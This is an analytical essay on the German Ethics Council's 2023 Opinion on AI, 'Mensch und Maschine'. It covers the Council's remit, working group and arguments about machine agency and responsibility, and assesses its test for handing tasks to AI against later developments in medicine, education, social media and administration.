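# The German Ethics Council's 2023 report on AI, "Mensch und Maschine", and its critics

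## The Council and how its AI report came about

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent expert body that advises the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, and the federal government. On 20 March 2023 it published a long report on artificial intelligence, *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines"). The Council calls such a report a *Stellungnahme*, which it translates as "Opinion". In it, the Council holds that software cannot act or bear responsibility, and that AI must widen what people can do and must not replace them. Critics have objected that the Opinion passes over the dangers of the most capable AI systems. How fair that objection is depends partly on the Council's task, who did the work and what AI could do at the time.

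### An adviser without powers

The Ethics Council Act of July 2007 established the Council. It was called the National Ethics Council until February 2008, according to *German Ethics Council*, an entry by the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE). The Act, which the Council reprints in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), provides for 26 members. The President of the Bundestag appoints half of them on the proposal of the Bundestag and half on that of the government. They serve for four years and can serve a second term. Members of a federal or state parliament or government cannot belong to the Council.

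Together, the members must cover the natural sciences, medicine, theology, philosophy, ethics, social questions, economics and law, and the Act also calls for a range of ethical approaches and opinions. Judging by their degrees, five of the Council's 24 members in 2023 came from law, five from the natural sciences, four from theology and three from medicine. Most of the rest had doctorates in philosophy or the humanities, among them a Protestant regional bishop.

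That is roughly the mixture one would choose for a bioethics council, and the Act is mainly concerned with bioethics. The Council's remit is the ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that research and development raise, "in particular" in the life sciences and their application to human beings. The words "in particular" leave room for AI, though it is not central to the remit. The Council had already published Opinions on two related subjects, big data and health in 2017 and robots in care in 2020.

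The Council may choose a topic itself, or the Bundestag or the government may commission an Opinion. Either way, the Council sends the finished text to both for their information before publishing it. Its advice is not binding, and the Act does not require either to reply. The Council's funding is modest, with two million euros from the Bundestag's budget in 2023 and an allowance for members of 500 euros a session.

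### From Schäuble's request to a working group

The Opinion began with a request from Wolfgang Schäuble, a former interior and finance minister who was then President of the Bundestag. Two parliamentary commissions of inquiry had been looking at AI and at vocational training in a digital economy. In October 2020 Schäuble asked the Council to supplement their work with a multidisciplinary Opinion on more basic ethical questions about the relation between human beings and machines, which could serve as a basis for the wider political debate about AI. By the Council's account in the Opinion, he asked for philosophical groundwork rather than an inventory of AI's risks, so a reader who expects an inventory is judging the Opinion by a task the Council was not given.

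The Council started work at the end of 2020 and set up a working group called "Mensch und Maschine", led by Judith Simon, a philosopher and professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg. Her deputy was Julian Nida-Rümelin, a Munich philosopher and a vice-chair of the Council, who had been Germany's federal commissioner for culture under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. He had already published on the distinction between "weak" and "strong" AI, and the Opinion cites two of his 2022 texts where it introduces that distinction. Alena Buyx, a physician and medical ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, chaired the Council and was also in the group.

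So did Armin Grunwald, professor of the philosophy and ethics of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Grunwald also ran the Bundestag's office for technology assessment, which advises members of parliament on the consequences of new technologies. The group had 17 members on the 2023 list, 16 of them from the Council. The seventeenth, the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann, stayed on as an outside member after his Council term ended in February 2021. The group therefore included two thirds of the Council, though Simon and Nida-Rümelin, both philosophers, presented the report to the press with Buyx.

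On 25 February 2021 the group held a public online hearing to learn what AI could do. Four researchers spoke: Ulrike von Luxburg and Matthias Bethge, both from Tübingen, on machine learning; Tanja Schultz from Bremen on how people and machines interact; and Stefan Remy from Magdeburg on AI in neuroscience. The edited transcript, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021), records that this was Grunwald's first session, a week after his appointment.

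Von Luxburg spoke first, and much of her talk resembles the later Opinion. She described machine learning as a search. The engineer sets a task, such as recognising skin cancer, and supplies example images that a doctor has labelled. The algorithm then searches a large space of mathematical functions for one that gives the right answers on those examples. She regarded this as optimisation and statistics, with nothing mysterious about it.

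She had gathered from a preliminary conversation that the Council wanted to know whether strong AI was coming. She said she saw no intelligence "far and wide". When a program plays a brilliant move in Go, she explained, it has searched differently from a human player, and people credit it with intelligence because they are astonished. She added that this was her personal view and that other speakers might disagree. She then asked the Council to concentrate on immediate problems and leave aside what might happen one day. She went on to discuss problems including bias and fairness. One of her examples was a program trained on journalists' texts. Given the pair "man, surgeon" and asked to complete "woman", it returned "nurse".

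The Opinion has the same priorities as this talk by a specialist in the theory of machine learning. That isn't enough to credit the talk with setting the Opinion's course, because the group may well have leaned that way already. Simon later wrote a discussion paper, *Generative AI* (2024), with von Luxburg and the lawyer Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann, who had advised the group on legal passages. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, published it.

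The Council also took outside advice on the fields where it meant to apply its ideas. Inge Molenaar and Ute Schmid advised it on AI in schools, in writing and at a second hearing behind closed doors, and Matthias May explained how doctors use algorithms in diagnosis. Schmid and the lawyer Wolfgang Schulz helped with the technical and legal passages.

### Was the Council unanimous?

The Opinion contains no dissenting vote, although members who disagree with a majority decision have the right to attach one. This is some evidence of unanimity, but not proof, because members who abstain are not named under the Council's rules of procedure.

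The report records disagreement in at least three places, two of them in the recommendations. On cameras and microphones that monitor pupils' attention and emotions, all members were sceptical and thought current technology unacceptable. Some would still allow such systems in future if they demonstrably improved learning and did no unacceptable harm to privacy and autonomy, while others wanted to ban them from schools. On social media, some members wanted to extend the legal rules that secure plurality, neutrality and objectivity in traditional media to platforms that work like news outlets. In both cases the report identifies the members only as "a part" of the Council, without names or numbers.

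The third disagreement is in a footnote and matters more for the philosophy. The Council states that the systems it discusses lack genuine understanding, but in the footnote it adds that members could not agree whether this holds only for present systems and those of the foreseeable future or for machines in principle. Buyx sounded firmer at the launch. In her prepared statement, printed in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pressekonferenz* (2023), she asked whether a strong, independent machine intelligence equal to human intelligence was possible and whether future machines could act intentionally. Her short answer was "no". Anyone who knows the Opinion only from the press conference will think the Council was more united on this point than it was.

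### What the document contains

The Opinion has three parts and contains 49 recommendations. Part I gives a short history of AI, explains how data and algorithms work, and then presents the philosophical core, with chapters on intelligence, reason, action and responsibility, and on how people and technology shape each other. The Council uses these chapters to develop a scheme for judging any handover of a task to a machine by whether it expands, diminishes or replaces human action. Part II applies the scheme to four fields, and Part III discusses ten topics that recur in all of them.

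| Part of the Opinion | Main subjects | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Research, diagnosis and treatment, including chatbots in psychotherapy | 9 |
| School education | Tutoring software, monitoring in the classroom, the role of teachers | 11 |
| Public communication | How platforms select and moderate content, advertising, trade in data | 10 |
| Public administration | Decision aids in social services, predictive policing | 9 |
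| Overarching topics | Among others: loss of skills, privacy, dependence on infrastructure, misuse, bias, transparency | 10 |

The Council chose the four fields as examples because AI had already changed them substantially or might soon. The report has no chapter on military uses or the labour market. The Council also decided not to cover the law in detail. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, and the Council briefly outlined the existing rules and guidelines before turning to what it considered its own level of analysis, the basic concepts through which people understand themselves.

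Sources differ on the length of *Mensch und Maschine*. The German National Library's record gives 402 pages, which agrees with the table of contents. Buyx spoke of 300 pages at the press conference, which fits the main text alone, at 303 pages without the summary and bibliography. Monika Landgraf, in a *Statement* for the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gave 287 pages. That figure most likely comes from an advance copy in a different layout, since the printed edition is a small book only 21 centimetres tall, but this is a guess. By any count it is among the longest Opinions the Council has produced, as Buyx pointed out in the Deutscher Ethikrat's newsletter, *Infobrief* (2023).

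Almost none of the full text is available in English. On the day of publication the German Ethics Council (2023) announced in a press release that a translation would follow "in due course". It then published *Humans and Machines* (2023), a translation of the executive summary and the recommendations. In July 2026 the Council still promised the full text "in due course" on its web page for *Humans and Machines*. The footnote on the members' disagreement and most of the argument behind the conclusions are only in the German text, so critics who rely on the English version are working from the conclusions.

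The Council's membership has changed since it wrote the Opinion. The terms of 20 of its 24 members ended in April 2024, and only 11 of the 20 could return. Buyx and Nida-Rümelin both left. The new Council was not formed until the end of that year, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025*.

### What AI was when the Council wrote

The Council deliberated for more than two years, nearly all of it before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The introduction cites ChatGPT as a reason the subject is urgent, and the links in one footnote on language software have access dates of December 2022 and January 2023, so the working group was still editing that winter. But the Opinion's question and four fields date from a period when most AI in use did one job, such as reading X-rays or ranking posts. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model. The Opinion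 appeared six days later, and the first of that spring's open letters on the dangers of AI came two days after the Opinion.

The Council wrote in its annual report that the report's timing could not have been better. That was surely right for publicity, but the timing was close to the worst possible for the contents, because the technology changed in public view just as the text was going to press. Buyx conceded in the newsletter that she had not expected ChatGPT and similar tools to arrive with such force.

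Readers need a few terms to follow the later dispute. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes by predicting one word after another. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and GPT-4 was one on the day the Opinion was published. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, whether or not it has a mind. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most of those tasks. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether caused by people misusing AI or by the AI itself.

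The Council instead distinguished between narrow, broad and strong AI. It defined narrow AI as software that simulates human abilities in one domain, and it put nearly every application of the time in this class. Broad AI works across domains. The Council thought language models such as GPT-3 were becoming broader because they could write about any subject, although writing was all they could do. Strong AI would go beyond even a perfect simulation of human thought and would have mental states, insight and emotions. The Council saw the difference between narrow and broad AI as one of degree, and the difference between these and strong AI as one of kind.

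The report devotes one sentence to AGI and superintelligence. The Council associates both terms with transhumanism, the idea that technology should take people beyond the limits of the human condition, and with talk of a "singularity", a point after which AI would improve itself beyond anyone's control. It then says that they will play no part in the rest of the report.

Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI experts, observes that "AGI" has become the usual name for what people used to call strong AI. Using it for the Council's strong AI is misleading, because the Council defines strong AI by whether it has a mind, while AGI is defined by performance. A machine could do most intellectual work as well as a person without having an inner life. The Council would call such a machine very broad AI. In early 2023, it thought that generally intelligent behaviour was still a long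 way off and would require a humanoid robot body.

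## Why the Council says machines cannot reason, act or be responsible

The Council set strong AI apart from every other kind because strong AI would have a mind, and in its view only a being with a mind can act. In the third chapter of the Opinion, the Deutscher Ethikrat builds an argument about responsibility on this point:

1. To act is to change the world purposefully, intentionally and under one's own control.
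2. Software changes the world but has no intentions, so it does not act.
3. Only a being that can act can bear moral responsibility.
4. Responsibility for what software does therefore stays with the people who develop, promote or use it.

Few philosophers would object to tying action to intention, but the claim that software has no intentions needs defending. The Council first introduces this claim as an assumption, saying that if one supposes machines do not pursue purposes, one cannot ascribe actions to them. Two pages later it makes the claim without the "if". It gives its reasons only afterwards, in a critique of functionalism, the view that a mental state is fully defined by what it does.

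Until then the Council relies on a practical reason. It wants to reserve the word "action" for people so that supposed actors do not multiply and the boundaries between concepts stay clear. This is a choice about usage, and some sociologists choose differently. Actor-network theory treats technical objects as actors, and Werner Rammert speaks of agency distributed between people and machines. The Council grants that actor-network theory can help observers notice effects of technology that a stricter concept of action hides, but objects that the theory leaves open how action and responsibility are connected.

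### Authorship, reason and responsibility

The Council's picture of human beings centres on authorship (*Autorschaft*), a person's capacity to originate their own actions for reasons and to answer for them. It starts from what it considers a universal experience, that people regard themselves and one another as the originators of certain events. Authors can follow principles they have set themselves. Someone who obeys an authority or keeps to a tradition can also be an author, provided they can take a stand on it, by resisting or giving in. Armin Grunwald, the technology-assessment expert in the working group, concluded in Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI therefore remains a means to ends that people set.

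The Council holds that authorship requires reason, and it sets a high standard for reason. It distinguishes theoretical reason, which aims at true judgements, from practical reason, which aims at responsible conduct that a person keeps up coherently over a long time. It lists eight abilities that practical reason needs, including understanding moral language, empathy, weighing conflicting goods, and justifying one's judgements to others. The Council concedes that AI may share some of these abilities, especially in following rules, but it holds that they depend on one another and belong to a living body and a culture. The list follows human psychology closely. Its last item is control of one's emotions and impulses. A being without impulses would not need that control, so software's lack of it is weak evidence that software cannot reason.

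The Council also defends human freedom against an objection from neuroscience. In experiments by Benjamin Libet, the brain began to prepare a movement before the person consciously decided to move, and some readers concluded that free will is an illusion. The Council answers that descriptions of neurons and reasons belong to different levels of language and cannot conflict, so people can still act for reasons even if neurons realise every mental process.

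Responsibility, finally, is a relation with five parts. The Council's own examples include software that supports decisions in a hospital:

| Part of the relation | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The people who developed the software, promoted it or use it |
| For what | Designing it, introducing it, applying it |
| To whom | Patients, and the staff who work with it |
| Before whom | One's own conscience, other people, the state's legal order |
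| Under which norm | For instance, the principle of not harming others |

The Council holds that only a person can be responsible. If a mistake in a self-driving car's software leads to an injury, the Council considers the programmer who made it negligent, as long as the programmer could have foreseen and avoided the harm. If nobody could have foreseen the mistake, the machine still isn't responsible, but it doesn't follow that a person is. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias, writing about learning machines, called this problem the "responsibility gap". The Council proposes sharing responsibility among those who design, commission, use and oversee a system, which it calls multi-actor responsibility. That is sensible, but it means that societies have to arrange for someone to be responsible, because the nature of machines doesn't imply that anyone is.

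One can also conclude that machines bear no responsibility without claiming that they have no intentions. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that the line between human and machine agency is absolute, and uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of an "intentional system", something to which one can ascribe purposes. Dennett counts computers among these systems. On his view, moral agents are only one kind of intentional system, and Spiegel compares artificial agents with infants and complex animals. The Council has no category for intentional systems that are not moral agents. It writes that if machines could influence the world actively, purposefully and under control, they would be capable of responsibility and one would have to treat them as persons. But a two-year-old who throws a cup on the floor to annoy a parent influences the world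 in this way, and nobody holds the child morally responsible.

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson think far better of machine ethics than the Council does, but they reach the same practical conclusion. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they want machines that make ethical decisions and act on them, but would blame the designers and builders for a machine's misconduct. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) cites another condition, from Christian List and Philip Pettit, that an agent must be able to form normative judgements to be held responsible, and adds that the theory begins to break down when applied to AI. The Council's practical conclusion is therefore better supported than the philosophy of mind behind it.

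### Why software has no intentions, according to the Council

In a statement the Deutscher Ethikrat printed for the press conference, Nida-Rümelin said the Council faced two opponents, those who see a human being as a highly developed machine and those who see AI as something like a human being. He had taken the same position in *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), written with Nathalie Weidenfeld. *Digitaler Humanismus* argues against treating people as machines or machines as people, and argues that technology should extend human abilities. The Opinion cites the book when describing the view, which the Council rejects, that the world is one all-embracing algorithm.

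Nida-Rümelin opened his statement with a passage from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that no phenomenon one sees from outside could ever be the intention itself. Nobody can see another person's intentions either, yet people routinely ascribe intentions to each other based on what they say and do. The Council therefore has to explain why similar evidence should not count for software.

The Council begins with the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine passes if questioners cannot reliably tell its answers from a person's. The Council sees this as a form of behaviourism, which reduces mental states to tendencies to behave in certain ways. On this view, pain would be a tendency to scream or cry. The Council responds with Hilary Putnam's imaginary "super-Spartans", who feel pain but never show it, which would be impossible if pain were only behaviour.

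Functionalism escapes this objection because it allows for inner states. It defines pain, roughly, as the state that injury causes and that, together with a creature's other states, makes the creature avoid the source. A super-Spartan can be in that state without showing it. Since the definition refers only to causes and effects, the state could occur in silicon as well as in neurons. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and it makes a thinking computer conceivable. Putnam helped found functionalism but, as the Council notes, later distanced himself from it.

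The Council's first argument against functionalism comes from Thomas Nagel. A bat finds its way by echolocation, and a person can learn everything about how this works without learning what it is like for the bat. Nagel argues that a functional description of a mental state is incomplete because it leaves out the experience, though he does not deny that such a description is possible or that mental states cause behaviour.

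Many philosophers find Nagel's argument persuasive, though functionalists such as Dennett deny that anything is left over once the functions have been explained. Even if Nagel is right that we cannot tell from behaviour and function whether a being has experiences, we also cannot tell from them that a machine has none, so his argument supports uncertainty better than it supports a "no". His argument also concerns experience, while the Council's account of action depends on intention. To connect the two, the Council would have to show that nothing can intend without feeling, and it does not argue for this separately.

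### Two versions of the Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room is meant to close part of that gap, because it deals with meaning. In the Council's version, a person in a room receives numbered questions in Chinese through a slot, uses a table to match each number to a ready-made answer, and passes the answer out. Readers outside may think that the person knows Chinese. The Council writes that neither the person nor the room as a whole does, though whoever drew up the table must have known it. It concludes that software applies rules of assignment and understands nothing.

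Searle described the Chinese room differently in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). The man in his room speaks English and has an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols purely by their shapes. He receives a story and questions about it, without knowing that is what they are, and composes sensible answers by following the rules. Searle was thinking of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues that could answer questions about details a story had left unstated, without drawing the answers from a finished list.

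A table of answers to every possible 20-word question from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10,000^20 = 10^80 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those questions would be nonsense, but the meaningful ones would still be far too many for anyone to write out. GPT-3, the language model the Council discusses, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to store such a table, so it has to compute its answers.

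The Council's table is also a poor argument against functionalism, the theory it is supposed to refute, though it is a good argument against relying on the Turing test. Ned Block described a similar machine in 1981, one that holds up its end of a conversation by looking up replies that people have stored in advance. He used it to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. A functionalist can agree with him, because looking up a number is not the kind of inner process that functionalists associate with understanding.

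A trained network also does not fit the claim that someone else must know the answers. No programmer at OpenAI matched Chinese questions with Chinese replies. Ulrike von Luxburg had explained to the Council in 2021 that the training procedure searches for a function that does well on examples. It is plausible that the people who wrote the training texts supplied the understanding needed to answer a question about a well-known novel, but less plausible for a question that nobody has ever answered. In its English summary, the Council replaces the table with "a precise set of instructions", which is closer to Searle's version, but it still credits the knowledge of Chinese to those who created the instructions.

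Searle's original argument still applies to language models. With enough paper and time, a man could do all of a model's calculations by hand and produce good Chinese without understanding a word of it. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the "systems reply", which Searle discussed in the same paper. According to this reply, the man is only one component, like a single region of a brain, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still know no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence that the other system doesn't understand it.

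The Council dismisses the systems reply in half a sentence by stating that the room as a whole knows no Chinese either, which is the point in dispute. Its own defence of free will also creates a difficulty. If a complete account in terms of neurons leaves room for reasons at another level, a functionalist may ask why a complete account in terms of symbols should leave no room for meaning. The Council could answer that people know their own reasons from the inside, whereas it is still in question whether software has a higher level at all. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on experience again, as it did before the Council brought in Searle.

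### Reason in a living body

The Council also argues that human reason is embodied. It follows the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in distinguishing the body as a physical object (*Körper*) from the living, feeling body (*Leib*) through which a person perceives and acts. In its view, thinking develops from the living body and the company of others from birth. Much of what people know is skill that they cannot put into words, and remembering is closer to interpreting one's past than to retrieving a file. The Council infers that human knowledge cannot be completely turned into formal rules, and that this limits the development of AI.

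This is an attractive description of human thought, but as a limit on AI it applies best to the programs of the 1970s and 1980s, for which engineers tried to write down an expert's knowledge rule by rule. Trained networks pick up patterns that no one has formulated. They learn to recognise a face, for instance, though nobody can state the rules for doing so.

The argument is also in tension with Searle's. An early reply to the Chinese Room proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, to connect its symbols to the world. Searle rejected this "robot reply" because the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. If he was right, only a living body could help. The Council's distinction between the two kinds of body allows for this, but in that case a better robot would be no closer to understanding.

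The chapter is not consistent about simulation either. The Council writes that thinking cannot be simulated because it is rooted in the living body. Yet it defines strong AI as going beyond a "possibly perfect" simulation of human cognition, and at the end of the chapter it expects future software to simulate human abilities increasingly widely and often surpass them. Perhaps the Council means that software can copy each ability but never the whole, though it does not say so explicitly.

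### How far the claim reaches

The members disagree in footnote 72 over whether machines lack understanding in principle or only for now, and this disagreement shows throughout the chapter. The Council says that the systems "available to date" lack the grasp of meaning that theoretical reason requires, and that treating machines as persons would be wrong now and in the "foreseeable future". It finds it "questionable" whether a machine could ever lead a coherent life guided by reasons. But it sets no time limit when it discusses the Chinese Room and the living body.

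These passages are hard to reconcile. The Chinese Room argument applies to any program, however good, so a member who accepted it should have accepted that software lacks understanding in principle. Those who resisted that conclusion may have doubted the argument, or may have been thinking of future machines that are more than software. Searle himself left that possibility open, since he regarded the brain as a machine and thought that an artefact with the same causal powers could think.

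Nida-Rümelin was as firm as Buyx at the launch. He said in the German Ethics Council's *Press release 02/2023* (2023) that AI "cannot substitute human intelligence, responsibility, or judgment".

### The Council's forecast about performance

The Council also made claims about performance, which are easier to check than its claims about minds. It wrote that generally intelligent behaviour was "functionally" still far off and would require a humanoid robot. It added that even very good language systems made mistakes suggesting that their performance could not rest on understanding.

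In July 2025, two years and four months after the Opinion appeared, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The contest's coordinators gave its work 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the pupils' time limit. The problems are new each year, so it could not simply look up stored answers.

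Gemini did this without a body. If the Council meant that demanding intellectual work requires a humanoid body, it was wrong. It can still defend its claim with its broader definition of generally intelligent behaviour, which includes coordinated movement in space. But then the need for a body follows from the definition rather than from a finding about AI.

Success in one contest, even a hard one, does not amount to general competence, and models have done badly at much easier tasks. In *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton, Taesiri and Nguyen showed simple drawings to four leading models of the time. The models often gave wrong answers when asked whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed or which letter of a word was circled.

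A defender of embodied reason might have predicted that the models would have trouble seeing, but these were gaps in a very wide range of abilities, and "far off" was a poor forecast. The Council also treats errors as evidence that a system does not understand, and that evidence has weakened as errors have become rarer.

The Council's definition of strong AI excludes even a perfect simulation of human thought, so no test score can refute its claim about minds. The Olympiad result does bear on the Council's remark, at the end of its chapter, that human beings are the species that can give and take reasons and be guided by them. A proof is a chain of reasons, and software can now write proofs that satisfy expert markers. The Council can still deny that the software was guided by those reasons as a mathematician is, but it can no longer cite the software's output as evidence.

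## The Council's test for using AI, and how industry, politicians and the press received it

The German Ethics Council argues that people remain responsible whatever the software does. If so, somebody has to answer for each decision to hand a task to a machine, and the Council designed its test for that decision. The test is based on human authorship and distinguishes handovers that expand what people can do, those that diminish it, and those that replace people. The Council calls these three terms an "analytical matrix". It never writes them out as a procedure, but it asks much the same questions in all four fields.

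### The test step by step

The test starts with a fairly specific task. "AI in schools" is too broad to judge, but drilling vocabulary and measuring pupils' attention can be judged separately. The Council then considers how much of a person's work the machine takes over. A vocabulary program takes over one exercise, while a tutoring system that works through a subject with a pupil takes over much of a lesson and sometimes the teacher's whole role. The more a machine takes over, the more rigorous an evaluation the Council wants.

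After that the Council asks whose options grow and whose shrink. Those who use a system are often not those who live with its results, so a program can widen a caseworker's options and narrow a claimant's. There are also effects that take years. People can come to depend on a technology, lose skills they no longer practise, or find that the older way of doing something has disappeared. For one task from each field, the Council's analysis comes to roughly this:

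| Task handed over | Whose options may expand | Whose options may shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for tumours on medical images | Patients whose cancer doctors find earlier | Doctors who lose practice |
| Tutoring a pupil in one subject | Pupils who learn at their own pace, teachers with less routine work | Pupils who spend more time alone |
| Choosing which posts a user sees | Users who find what they want faster | Users who no longer judge for themselves what is relevant |
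| Forecasting a jobseeker's prospects | Officials who can check a hunch against data | Jobseekers who get less help because of a wrong or biased forecast |

The Council concludes that handing tasks over to AI should expand people's capacity to act, and that nobody should do so to diffuse or evade responsibility. It rules out completely replacing people in activities that can only achieve their purpose if people meet one another.

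At the launch, Buyx said that AI must not replace people, which is stricter than the report. In a statement that the Deutscher Ethikrat printed with hers, Nida-Rümelin said that AI tools could replace teachers in some areas, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, as long as the relationship between teacher and pupil did not suffer. Part of the confusion comes from the three terms, because replacing someone is a choice, while expansion and diminishment are its effects. One can replace a person in a tedious task to expand what that person can do.

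The test is weaker where one group gains and another loses. In one recommendation the Council wants to ensure that some people's gains do not come at the expense of others, especially disadvantaged groups. Applied literally, this would rule out most useful systems, because someone nearly always loses something. In its closing paragraphs the Council asks only that people take such losses into account, and it does not say how large a gain would justify how large a loss. A school or ministry can use the test to work out what it needs to find out, but it will still have to make most of the judgments itself.

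### From advice to decision

Many AI systems only give recommendations, and an official or a doctor makes the final decision. The Council doubts that this is much protection, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

In a hypothetical welfare office, a program recommends approving or refusing each application. The caseworker can agree with one click. The caseworker may also overrule the program, but has to explain why in writing and will look bad if the program turns out to have been right. After some months the caseworker rarely disagrees, so the program's output determines nearly every decision, even though it is still officially advice and nobody decided to replace the caseworker.

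To counter this incentive, the Council recommends that authorities examine whether officials should have to justify following a machine's recommendation rather than departing from it. This is one of the most original ideas in the Opinion, but an official in a hurry could satisfy the requirement by pasting the program's own explanation into the file. For medicine, the Council wants manufacturers to present results in a way that makes the danger visible and prompts doctors to check whether a suggestion is plausible.

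Caseworkers are sometimes right to follow a machine, though. If a program is right more often than they are, overruling it at random will make the results worse. The Council's concern is still reasonable, since a systematic error can go unnoticed for years if nobody checks. But checking takes time, and people who check will sometimes reject a correct recommendation.

### The person rated 99% likely to offend

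At the launch, Judith Simon gave the example of software that predicts with 99% probability that a person will commit a crime. Even then, she said, we can never know whether the person in front of us belongs to the other 1%.

Suppose the rating is accurate, and about 990 of every 1,000 people who receive it go on to offend. If the authorities detain all 1,000 in advance, they lock up about ten people who would never have committed a crime, and no one can say which ten. Better data might reduce the ten to five, but the rating would still describe a group and could not show which of its members would offend.

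One can object that this applies to every forecast. A probation officer who expects someone to reoffend is also guessing, often without knowing how many such guesses turn out right. So Simon's example is an argument against treating any forecast as a verdict on a person, whether it comes from a human or from software. But a biased program can affect far more people than a prejudiced officer, because it processes many officers' cases. The Council also points out that under German law, weighing consequences is never enough to decide what is lawful, because people have unconditional rights. On that view, raising the figure to 99.9% would not by itself justify detention either.

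The same rating can pass the Council's test in one use and fail it in another. If the police detain people because of it, ten in a thousand lose their freedom although they were no danger. If a social worker uses it to decide whom to offer support, ten people get an offer they did not need. The Council accepts predictions as an aid under the right conditions, but not as a definitive assessment.

Austria's AMAS system predicts a jobseeker's chances of returning to work. The Council cites the criticism that it puts the goals of a restrictive fiscal policy ahead of the welfare system's purpose of responding to each person's need. Better accuracy would not remove this problem. Even with perfect forecasts, an employment office would have to decide whether to give people with low scores more help, because they need it, or less, because the money would achieve more elsewhere. An office that ties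 its budget to the score has chosen one of these policies, possibly without anyone debating the choice.

The Council adds that the conversation with a caseworker is itself part of the help. People who take part in working out what they need can come to feel able to change something. The Council thinks that without this feeling, even material support may have hardly any lasting effect.

### Schools and social media

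The Council rejects replacing teachers completely, even where schools are short of staff or teachers are poorly trained. It understands education as learning to judge and decide for oneself, which it thinks requires another person. It is fairly relaxed about tools that take over a small part of the work and demonstrably help, such as robots that let a pupil attend class from a distance. According to the Council's annual report, Simon said at an online event in December 2023 that the standard that AI should expand people's options applied especially to generative AI, which produces text or pictures.

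The Council's members rejected using the technology of the time to monitor pupils' attention, partly because they doubted that it could measure attention precisely and without systematic bias. They disagreed about whether to ban such monitoring permanently.

Both groups applied the same test, but members who remained open to monitoring thought a benefit could outweigh the loss of privacy, while those who wanted a ban thought no benefit could justify it. The test cannot settle this disagreement because it has no rule about which losses people may trade for gains.

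On social media, algorithms have already replaced people in selecting almost all content, and most companies set them to keep users on the platform and show them suitable advertising. The Council wants platforms to offer content without personalised selection and to let users choose to see views opposed to their own. It also suggests considering a public European platform alongside the private ones. This platform would have no commercial interest in how long people stay, and could be run by a foundation independent of the state.

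The case for such a platform is hard to assess because, as the Council concedes, the data on how social media affects public opinion are partly unclear or contradictory. Nobody therefore knows how much harm a public alternative would prevent. It would also have to draw users away from services that companies have carefully designed to keep them.

### The medical rules and the evidence of 2026

Two of the Council's rules for medicine are in tension. If careful studies show that an AI application is better than conventional methods, it must be available to all relevant patients. But AI must not fully replace doctors, even in fields with severe staff shortages.

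A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women is relevant to the rule about access. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

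Whether this makes the system "superior" depends on the outcome used to judge it, which the Council does not specify. The system meets the condition if the outcome is cancer detection. A health service that required proof that the system prolongs lives would have to wait years, and would miss some cancers in the meantime.

The trial is compatible with the ban on replacing doctors, since radiologists worked with the AI. But interim results had shown that the AI cut their reading workload by 44%, the news service ecancer reported in January 2026. The Council says AI in healthcare must not lead to staff reductions, and a hospital that can save so much reading time will be tempted to cut staff anyway.

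"Mensch und Maschine" also warns of deskilling, the loss of skills through lack of practice. The German, Austrian and Swiss ethics councils discussed this risk in Vienna in October 2023, using radiology as the example. According to the German Ethics Council, participants feared that if doctors fell out of practice, eventually no one would be able to check the machine's diagnoses, though they also heard that new techniques can add skills. Detection rates from a trial are not enough to establish which expectation is right, because they do not measure how well radiologists will read images unaided in ten years.

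Utah is trying out something closer to replacement. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported on a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

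After the 500th patient, people can receive a prescription that no doctor has seen. The Council wants a person at the end of every technical process who has the power to decide and must take responsibility for the decision. Reviewing a weekly sample does not meet that requirement for prescriptions outside the sample. Yet patients who would otherwise wait for an appointment gain an option, and doctors seem to lose little by writing fewer prescriptions for acne cream. If the pilot proves safe, it expands people's options even though it breaks the Council's rule about who decides.

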